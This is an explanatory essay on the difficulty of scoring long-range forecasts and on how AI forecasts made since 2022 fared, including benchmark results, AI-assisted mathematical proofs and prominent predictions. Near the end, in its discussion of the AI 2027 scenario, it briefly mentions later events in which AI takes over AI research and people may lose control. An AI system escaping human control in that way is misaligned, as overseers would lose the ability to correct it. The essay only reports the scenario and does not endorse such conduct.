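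Forecasts of how large an event will be are harder to score than forecasts of whether it will happen. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that two forecasts can have arbitrarily different tails and still get almost the same expected score under any proper scoring rule. Suppose one forecaster gives losses above some threshold a Pareto tail with an α of 2. Another gives that tail a 99.9% probability and a much heavier one, with an α of 0.5, a 0.1% probability. For a loss above the threshold, they put the probability that it exceeds ten times the threshold at 1.00% and 1.03%, a difference too small to detect in any realistic record. The second forecaster's probability that it exceeds 10,000 times the threshold is about 1,000 times the first's. The average loss above the threshold is twice the threshold under the first forecast and infinite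 under the second. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the proof and finds no benefit in using proper scoring rules to judge whether a forecast has the right tail.

### Two hundred questions that count as ten

A tournament could ask 200 questions about AI, but few of them would be independent. Whether a model passes a certain test, whether a company's revenue doubles and whether a government passes an emergency law all depend on how fast AI improves. If the scores on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, the average score is only as informative as the average over

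n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 200 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 10. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also 10.

Forecasters can also gain from gambling when many questions depend on the same cause. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and 50 questions all resolve yes if progress is fast and no if it is slow. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A gambler who says 100% on every question scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's average of 0.5 is twice as bad, but in a contest that rewards only the winner, the gambler has a 50% chance of beating every honest entrant. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to raise the chance of winning instead of the chance that each was correct.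 They suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess can't decide the result.

Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster can look well calibrated by always quoting the base rate. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This observer looks badly calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% forecasts did. The better-informed forecast still does better under the scoring rules, with a total Brier score of 0.85 against 0.99 for the base rate (lower is better). Likewise, someone who gave every open mathematical conjecture a 0.6% chance of being resolved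 in a normal year could be well calibrated for decades without having any idea which would be resolved next.

### Scoring a date distribution while waiting

A judge can start scoring forecasts of AGI's date before AGI arrives. Each year, the judge checks whether AGI arrived, given that it had not arrived before, and scores the probability the forecast gave to that outcome. Adding the logarithmic scores across years is equivalent to multiplying these probabilities.

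Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 10% chance each year and forecaster B gives it 2%. A's forecast implies a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of five years without the event, and B's implies 90% (0.98⁵), so five years without it favour B by about 1.5 to 1. If the event instead first happens in the third year, A gave that outcome a probability of 8.1% (0.9² × 0.1) and B gave it 1.9% (0.98² × 0.02), so the evidence favours A by about 4 to 1.

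| Year | If the event has not happened by the end of that year | If it happens in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 for B | 5 to 1 for A |
| 3 | 1.3 to 1 for B | 4.2 to 1 for A |
| 5 | 1.5 to 1 for B | 3.6 to 1 for A |
| 10 | 2.3 to 1 for B | 2.3 to 1 for A |
| 20 | 5.5 to 1 for B | about even |
| 35 | 20 to 1 for B | 3.6 to 1 for B |

Someone who trusted A and B equally at the start should put 60% on B after five years without the event, which is a reason to lean towards B but not to dismiss A. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in B's favour would take 35 years without the event.

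A forecast of when an event will happen can be tested only on the years that have already passed. The median LEAP expert's forecasts imply an overall chance of about 20% that AGI will arrive by 2039. If 2039 ends without AGI, that outcome will favour the forecast of a sceptic who says 10% over the experts' forecast by only 9 to 8. It will not favour either of two forecasts that differ only about the years after 2060.

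Year-by-year scoring also avoids a bias in the records of forecasting platforms, because it scores open questions for each year in which the event doesn't happen. A question written in 2023 about whether something will happen before 2040 can close by 2026 only if the answer is yes. A judge who looks only at closed questions of this kind would therefore conclude that the people who expected everything to happen were right. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, but can grade the answers only if they have already found it. In at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set for AI forecasters, and at least 10% in another, the answer could be inferred from the fact that the question had already closed.

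### Short-range questions as proxies

Because this is so slow, researchers look for substitutes they can score sooner. The simplest is to give more weight to long-range forecasts from people who do well on questions that resolve within a few years. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, this method gave no reason to favor either the superforecasters or the experts, because both groups did about equally well on the 38 near-term questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

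Thirty-eight questions can be enough to identify a bad forecaster but are too few to rank good ones. If one forecaster correctly says 60% on each question and another says 50%, the evidence after 38 independent questions favors the first by only about 2 to 1 on average. A larger doubt is whether the questions are relevant to extinction. Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off in which questions that a judge can settle quickly and clearly tend to have a debatable connection with it, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how fast accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens.

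A record of forecasts about a similar rare event is more relevant. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) adds up biosecurity experts' and futurists' estimates of the chance that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022, and compares the total with the number of attacks. The low ends of the experts' ranges add up to 1.23 attacks, the midpoints to 2.75 and the high ends to 5.4. There was apparently one attack. If attacks are independent, this ten-year result favours the low total over the middle one by only 2 to 1, and a true expectation of 2.75 would still produce one attack or none 24% of the time.

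### Early indicators agreed in advance

Forecasters can also agree beforehand on events that would count as warnings. Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of indicators that are each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another, so that each adds new information. They also propose conditional trees, which start with an event that will either happen or not within a few years and branch into forecasts of what would follow in each case.

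To choose the events, they calculate an *evidence ratio*, which is the difference between the panel's average forecast of the disaster if the event happens and its average forecast if it doesn't, divided by the typical spread of forecasts in each case. Suppose a panel gives an AI catastrophe an average chance of 12% if AI passes some demanding test by 2030 and 4% if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in both cases. The ratio is 8/4, or 2. For an unrelated event, such as the Red Sox winning the World Series, the two averages should be about the same and the ratio close to zero.

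A useful indicator must also have a reasonable chance of happening. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the estimated risk of nuclear extinction, but it is so unlikely that forecasters would learn almost nothing from including it in a tournament. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely, but it would barely change the estimate.

The evidence ratio measures how much the panel thinks an event matters, so a panel that shares a false theory can give a useless indicator a high ratio. Indicators also go out of date. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years, with the best models reaching nearly full marks, so a score that once seemed alarming may soon be routine. They prefer to track several imperfect signals together, such as time horizons, results on private benchmarks and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps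 them.

Forecasters who agree on an indicator should therefore each write down how much its outcome would change their long-range estimate. Someone who correctly predicted that a milestone would be reached by 2028 has shown some understanding of AI progress, but this supports their forecast of catastrophe only if that forecast depended on the milestone.

### Coherence tests

Forecasts that break the rules of probability are wrong whatever happens. The chance of a war in the next three years can't be lower than the chance of a war in any one of them, and extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100. AI Impacts' combined forecasts failed a test of this kind when they put the automation of all occupations 69 years after the automation of all tasks. The 272 experts' separate estimates for 24 AI risks could be checked in a similar way.

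The size of an inconsistency can serve as a score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a disaster with a million deaths by 2050. Asked about causes separately, the same person gives 1.5% to a cyberattack, 1.5% to an engineered disease and 1% to everything else, counting each disaster under one cause only. These add up to 4%. The forecaster should then be willing to pay 4 cents in total for three tickets, one for each cause, that together pay $1 if the disaster happens, and to sell for 2 cents a single ticket that also pays $1 if it happens. Someone who sold the forecaster the three tickets and bought the single one would gain 2 cents, the size of the inconsistency, whether or not the disaster happened.

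Karger and colleagues consider coherence checks especially valuable for probabilities close to zero, where even careful people are erratic and outcomes give little feedback. But a coherent forecast can still be very wrong. Someone who gives every AI disaster a one-in-a-trillion chance can easily pass, and so can someone who expects the world to end next year. Coherence checks can reveal careless thinking, but they can't show which of two careful forecasters is more accurate.

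### Predicting other people's forecasts

*Reciprocal scoring* gives forecasters feedback within days on questions that may take a century to resolve. The organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other's forecasts. If a team believes the other is working hard to find the truth, its best prediction of the other's answer is its own best estimate of the truth.

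That belief is essential because if each team expects the other to write 50% without thinking, both can write 50% and score perfectly. Karger and colleagues want rules that discourage collusion and lazy guessing. They cite an earlier experiment in which forecasts of other people's forecasts were often as accurate as forecasts of the events themselves. But the experiment covered short-run questions, and they concede that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

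The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted others best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Clancy reports the estimated chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, for the fifths of participants who predicted others best and worst.

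| Skill at predicting others | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Bottom fifth | 7% | 32% |

The pattern also held for AI. According to Hadshar's write-up for the institute, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among AI experts, it was 0.24% in the top fifth and 3% overall.

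Clancy counts this as a reason to prefer the lower forecasts, because people who can predict what others will say probably understand the opposing arguments. Another reason is that the participants most worried about AI also gave higher odds to disasters unrelated to technology, such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes. The most worried third gave such disasters a 0.14% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Clancy suspects that pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophe, whereas superforecasters who are too pessimistic or too optimistic get corrected by results. Clancy puts the chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth at about three in four.

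The argument from general pessimism has some force, but the argument from reciprocal scores is weaker, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. This tendency alone can produce the pattern in the table. Suppose the group's median forecast is 1%, and everyone guesses that median by taking the geometric mean of its true value and their own forecast. Someone who believes 1% guesses 1% and is right. Someone who believes 10% guesses 3.2% and misses by 2.2 percentage points, while someone who believes 0.1% guesses 0.3% and misses by 0.7. The most worried forecaster therefore gets the worst score, even if the true risk is 10%.

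Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts, and they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. Only 16 superforecasters and 5 experts in the top fifths answered on AI. Nobody has yet tested whether people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate over many decades. Reciprocal scores can't establish which side is right, though a high score is good evidence that someone has listened to the other side.

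### When nobody is left to keep score

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that nobody can collect a prize or be congratulated if the world ends. This undermines even a proper scoring rule, because forecasts of extinction are graded only if it doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% would then get a Brier score of 0.01 for saying so and a perfect 0 for answering 0%, so the rule rewards people for denying the risk. Reciprocal scoring removes this incentive because the organisers can pay before anyone knows the outcome.

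Anyone who checks the record of extinction predictions must be alive to do so, and would therefore find that every prediction had failed, whether the risk had been high or low. This weakens the popular argument, discussed in Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people underestimate natural risks that could wipe out all observers, because they can only look back on periods that life survived. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 such periods, about 50 would be quiet, 5 would have an eruption that life survived and 45 would have a fatal one. Survivors see only the first two kinds, so they count eruptions in 5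 out of 55 periods, or 1 in 11. The true rate, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high.

The main published objection is *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by Thomas (2024), which follows an earlier forum essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out the evidence provided by survival itself. If eruptions were so frequent and deadly, life would almost certainly have ended long ago.

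This example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the geological record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which life survived. The chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 under one hypothesis and 1/11 under the other.

1. Life survives 11 periods with a probability of 0.14% if the chance is 1/2, and 39% if it is 1/11. Survival favours the lower rate by 281 to 1.
2. Among histories in which life survives, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1/2. The record therefore favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1.
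3. Together they favour the lower rate by 281/3.9, or 72 to 1.

Counting eruptions without allowing for survivors also gives 72 to 1. Using only the second step makes the record seem misleading, and Thomas believes Ćirković and colleagues rely too much on that step.

Thomas supports this with the example of a Martian called Jill, who watches the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. Jill could have seen the Earth die, so nobody would deny that its survival is evidence for her that the risk is low. An Earthling with the same facts has no reason to conclude anything different. Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute how people should reason before they know who they are, because learning which person you are can favour histories with fewer people. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about chances, such as judging from tosses whether a coin is fair, should not depend on how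 many people will exist as a result.

Thomas seems to have the stronger argument. If survival never counted as evidence, a prophet who was certain that the world would end on Tuesday would be just as credible on Wednesday. The dispute matters a great deal for natural risks, because humans have survived for about 200,000 years. Taken at face value, this record is about a million times more likely if the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000.

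For AI, both views lead to almost the same conclusion, because the record is short and few of those who warned were certain. Suppose one person had given a 10% chance of extinction from AI by now, and another had given 0.1%. On Thomas's view, survival favours the second person by 0.999 to 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1. If survival is not evidence either way, the ratio is 1 to 1. The tournament's forecasts for 2030 are even harder to separate. The AI experts' median chance of extinction from AI by then was 200 times the superforecasters', but survival to the end of 2030 would favour the superforecasters by only 1.0002 to 1.

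## How forecasts made since 2022 have fared

Forecasts of extinction may never be scored, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI have come due since 2022. Most forecasters underestimated what AI systems would be able to do, but did better on AI's effects on the wider economy. Several famous people, however, expected too much too soon.

### The 2022 tournament, three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, and the organisers published the scores that September. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group assigned in 2022 to the eventual results on four tests of AI.

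| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results alone favours the experts over the superforecasters by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the combined ratio is probably closer to that of a single result.

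Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the tournament doesn't show that forecasters underestimate new technology in general.

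Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so we can't infer much from their success about forecasting AI benchmarks in particular. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat assuming no change, but none that it beat extending the trend.

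Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk. A superforecaster's mistake in giving AI a 2% chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad is therefore little reason to distrust the same person's low estimate of extinction risk.

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran forecasting contests on benchmarks such as MATH from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt's own predictions were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. Researchers could also be badly wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports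 that in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay.

### People who expected fast progress

A group that believed in fast progress predicted benchmark scores much better. The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 people's answers with what happened. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

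| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
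| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The respondents' worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Some had expected companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores for fear of scrutiny.

The respondents' forecasts were less accurate for events outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly twice what they forecast, partly because the $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the December figure gives about $19 billion, which is still too low. Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear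 risks from medium to high, which it did. But public concern rose much less than they expected.

People in this survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about the next year than the other respondents. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not indicate whose long-range view was better.

### LEAP's first results

Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but AI has already passed some levels that its panelists expected it to reach years from now. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several LEAP forecasts with outcomes up to October. The table combines these comparisons with figures from the panel's organisers.

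| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | about 4% | 5.7% |

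The forecasts were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems like those that might occupy a mathematics PhD student for several days. According to Murphy and colleagues, only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% by 2030. AI passed that level more than four years before the end of 2030. Todd, who is also on the panel, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and thought this was more optimistic than most forecasts. The AI Digest's readers correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025, so people knew enough at the time to make a better forecast.

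Todd gives two reasons for the mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also did not realize that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

The second mistake is easier to see in odds. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, on which steady progress multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor each year. Projecting FrontierMath's best score to the end of 2026 this way gives an answer that depends heavily on the starting point, though both answers below are far above 32%. The best score was 2% before OpenAI's o3 model, 24% with o3 at the end of 2024, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. The odds rose about 34-fold from the 2% score to the 40.7% score, and another such rise would give 96%. They rose only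 2.2-fold from the 24% score, and another such rise would give 60%.

The panel's own data show a smaller miss on the time horizon than Todd's summary does. According to Todd, most people expected three hours, and AI reached that in April. The panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May, and the longest 80% horizon at the start of that period was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This was slightly more than the public's median forecast for the end of the year and slightly less than the medians of the other two groups. The panel's error became clear only later, since the working-week tasks reported in November suggest an 80% horizon of around seven hours.

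The forecast for AI-assisted work was too low for a different reason. The organisers had shown panelists a starting figure of 2% of US working hours, from an early version of a paper. A later version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who expected 4% by the end of 2025 was predicting that the share would double, but if the midpoint is right, it rose by a factor of only 1.4. The panel may have overestimated growth and still forecast too low a share because its starting figure was too low.

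### Navier–Stokes

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. The latest survey of AI researchers listed in AI Impacts' *FAQ* is from December 2024. In it, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, Navier–Stokes, 21 months after the survey.

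An error of 28 years makes the researchers seem more certain than they probably were. Someone who expected a constant hazard rate and a median wait of 30 years would have made a poor forecast, but would still have given a 4% chance of a solution within 21 months.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts that 277 experts made in August and September 2025. Their median probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

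These medians are close to what the past record alone would suggest. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. From that record, the formula for events that can recur gives a 16% chance that somebody solves another by the end of 2027, 32% by the end of 2030 and 62% by the end of 2040. Many panelists with low forecasts cited this record. Those with high forecasts, who were right, mostly ignored it or argued that AI had changed the process.

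Many of the optimists also had specific evidence from the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, not DeepMind, solved it about two months after that period ended. Most forecasters who gave low probabilities either didn't mention the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

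The sceptics' mathematical arguments were reasonable at the time. Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem. Several panelists thought that language models could recombine existing methods but would need an entirely new architecture to produce a deep idea. Todd gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027 for a similar reason, having expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights.

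Some of the low forecasts may not turn out to be wrong. Many sceptical panelists thought the prize's two-year waiting period ruled out 2027 whatever AI achieved, and they were right if the question resolves only when the prize is awarded. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) also set conditions beyond a correct proof. It required an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its median forecast was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered.

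A few forecasts were not too late. On a play-money market called *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, traders put a 55% probability on 2025 to 2029 while all six remaining problems were still open. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy". On *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a Metaculus question with 230 forecasters, the probability stood at 38% at some point after mid-November 2025, so forecasters took AI seriously even though they thought a human solution more likely.

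### The Riemann hypothesis

Forecasters gained much stronger evidence on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had worked through the proof, and quoted a mathematician who called the implications "staggering".

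Forecasts moved earlier, but by far too little. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested that month that an AI-assisted proof of the full Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Metaculus showed a date in the 2040s in July. It still showed 2035 days before Levent Alpöge's announcement on 20 November, as Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

The Metaculus date was probably later than what active forecasters believed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many people don't update their entries. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasters last answered in July, when they all said 2045, and the other 20 now say 2029. A simple median is still 2045, although everyone who answered recently expects a proof 16 years sooner. Mowshowitz thinks the true expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035 but well after 2026.

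Superforecasters on LEAP came closer, giving a 10% chance that somebody would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). One miss at 10% is little evidence of poor forecasting.

Alpöge's timeline starts with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October and ends on 16 November with the proof of a generalised version of the hypothesis. The announcement came four days later, so for at least four days the public was forecasting an event that had already happened.

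Claude, the AI model that helped to find the proof, made a worse forecast than the superforecasters. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Its answer was slightly below the 0.065% implied by 167 years without a proof, so the forecast showed no sign of accounting for what AI had done that year.

Claude reviewed the mistake and concluded that its biggest error was not treating the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask whether a 167-year-old problem will be solved within 40 days unless something has happened. To illustrate how much this could matter with an invented figure, suppose people are 100 times as likely to ask such a question if a proof has just appeared or is about to.

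| Chance before considering why someone asked | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |

Allowing for the question would have raised Claude's forecast almost a hundredfold, but it would still have been below 5%, so the low starting figure was also a serious error. Mowshowitz agrees that Claude made several other mistakes and had no basis for its confidence.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between a team of the ten best forecasting bots and ten professionals. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Despite their skill on ordinary questions, Claude and most people relied on a base rate that no longer applied.

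### Five per cent to fifty in a week

Before the Riemann proof, traders in a real-money market put the chance that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 at 5%. Within about a week after the proof, they put it above 50%.

That change multiplies the odds by at least 19. To justify it, traders would have to think the Riemann proof at least 19 times as likely if P versus NP is solved before 2028 as if it isn't. They might have thought so if they had believed AI incapable of such work until November. But anyone who had followed Navier–Stokes and the October results should already have expected more from AI, and should therefore have started above 5% and moved less.

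Mowshowitz calls the new price an overreaction and the old one too low. The market also gave a 16% chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026, then 37 days away. He thinks an answer by then is possible but 16% is too high. The prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 seemed to him too low and inconsistent with the others. Traders appear to have concentrated on the nearest dates. A problem that AI had not solved by 2028 would still have a good chance of being solved in the years after that.

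### Predictions that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions. By September it had settled five, and four of those had failed:

- Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
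- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years.

The only successful forecast was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Hinton's prediction has two parts, and the Ledger grades the one about jobs. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, so hospitals still needed them. The headcount doesn't show whether AI could read scans better than a radiologist, because hospitals may keep hiring radiologists for the rest of the job. Altman's prediction is harder to grade, since companies did use agents in 2025 and much depends on what it means to join a workforce. Musk's is easy to grade, because no AI at the end of 2025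 was better than every human at everything.

The Ledger selects the loudest predictions, and bold predictions about the near future are the first to fail, so one success in five is not a fair measure of how often such people are right. It also lists forecasts by Yann LeCun, who said human-level AI was a decade away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expected it in five to ten years. It is too soon to show that either forecast was too early.

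Todd, who looked mainly at the past 18 months, judges the leaders of AI companies less harshly, finding most of them only slightly too optimistic. A reader who assumed that their six-month predictions would take 6 to 18 months would have done well. That rule still allows events to take up to three times as long as predicted. It would turn a prediction of human-level AI in three years into a range of three to nine years, though nobody has tested it over such a long period.

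Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on the economy so far. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and by October 2026 neither GDP nor employment had shown a large effect. The forecasters deserve some credit, because they were underestimating the technology at the same time. But the economy was easier to forecast than the technology, since someone who knew nothing about AI could have assumed that growth and employment would stay near their usual levels.

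### How closely events have followed AI 2027

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its scenario seemed extreme to many readers. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. By that estimate, the first 16 months of real events covered roughly 11 to 14 months of the scenario. At the same pace, an event that the scenario placed in April 2027 would happen between July 2027 and February 2028.

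The average combines some forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Progress on long tasks was slower than forecast. METR's measurement of 3.1 hours came more than four months after the scenario's curve had reached four hours.

The forecasters also expected a small delay. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described the most likely course of events, or mode, instead of the median. When a distribution of dates has a long tail of late ones, its mode comes before its median, so events will usually unfold more slowly than in the scenario. Progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace is an impressive result for a forecast that many people thought absurd. However, that figure comes partly from the forecasters' own assessment, and it covers only the first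 and least dramatic part of the scenario. The later events, in which AI takes over AI research and people may lose control, remain untested.

### Which questions have resolved

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would perform, and how soon, on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming. Those who relied on long historical records, or averaged an old trend with a faster new one, were especially likely to make this error. Predictions that AI would quickly replace workers or alarm the public have more often been too early. Revenue is the main exception, since it grew faster than even enthusiasts expected.

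Whether forecasters appear too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI progress depends partly on the choice of questions. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament in which forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. The results of a tournament with few questions about benchmarks could have suggested that forecasters were too optimistic.

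LEAP's forecasts for 2030 can be proved too low before that year but not too high, so early results have the same bias as those from questions that can close early only if the answer is yes. AI has already exceeded the FrontierMath forecast. The same experts expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 and AI-discovered drugs to earn 5% of the sales of recently approved medicines. If those forecasts are too high, nobody can be sure until 2030.

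The fairest tests resolved every question on a fixed date, whatever the answer. The AI Digest's survey came close to this, and its respondents' benchmark forecasts were only slightly too low overall. The resolved tournament questions also had fixed dates, but forecasters there underestimated AI progress by a large margin. So the underestimates are real, but their size depends on who made the forecast.

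The 2026 misses on FrontierMath, Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis and the time horizon are also related, because all four outcomes reflect the same burst of progress in models that reason at length. Anyone who failed to foresee that progress was likely to be wrong about all four.

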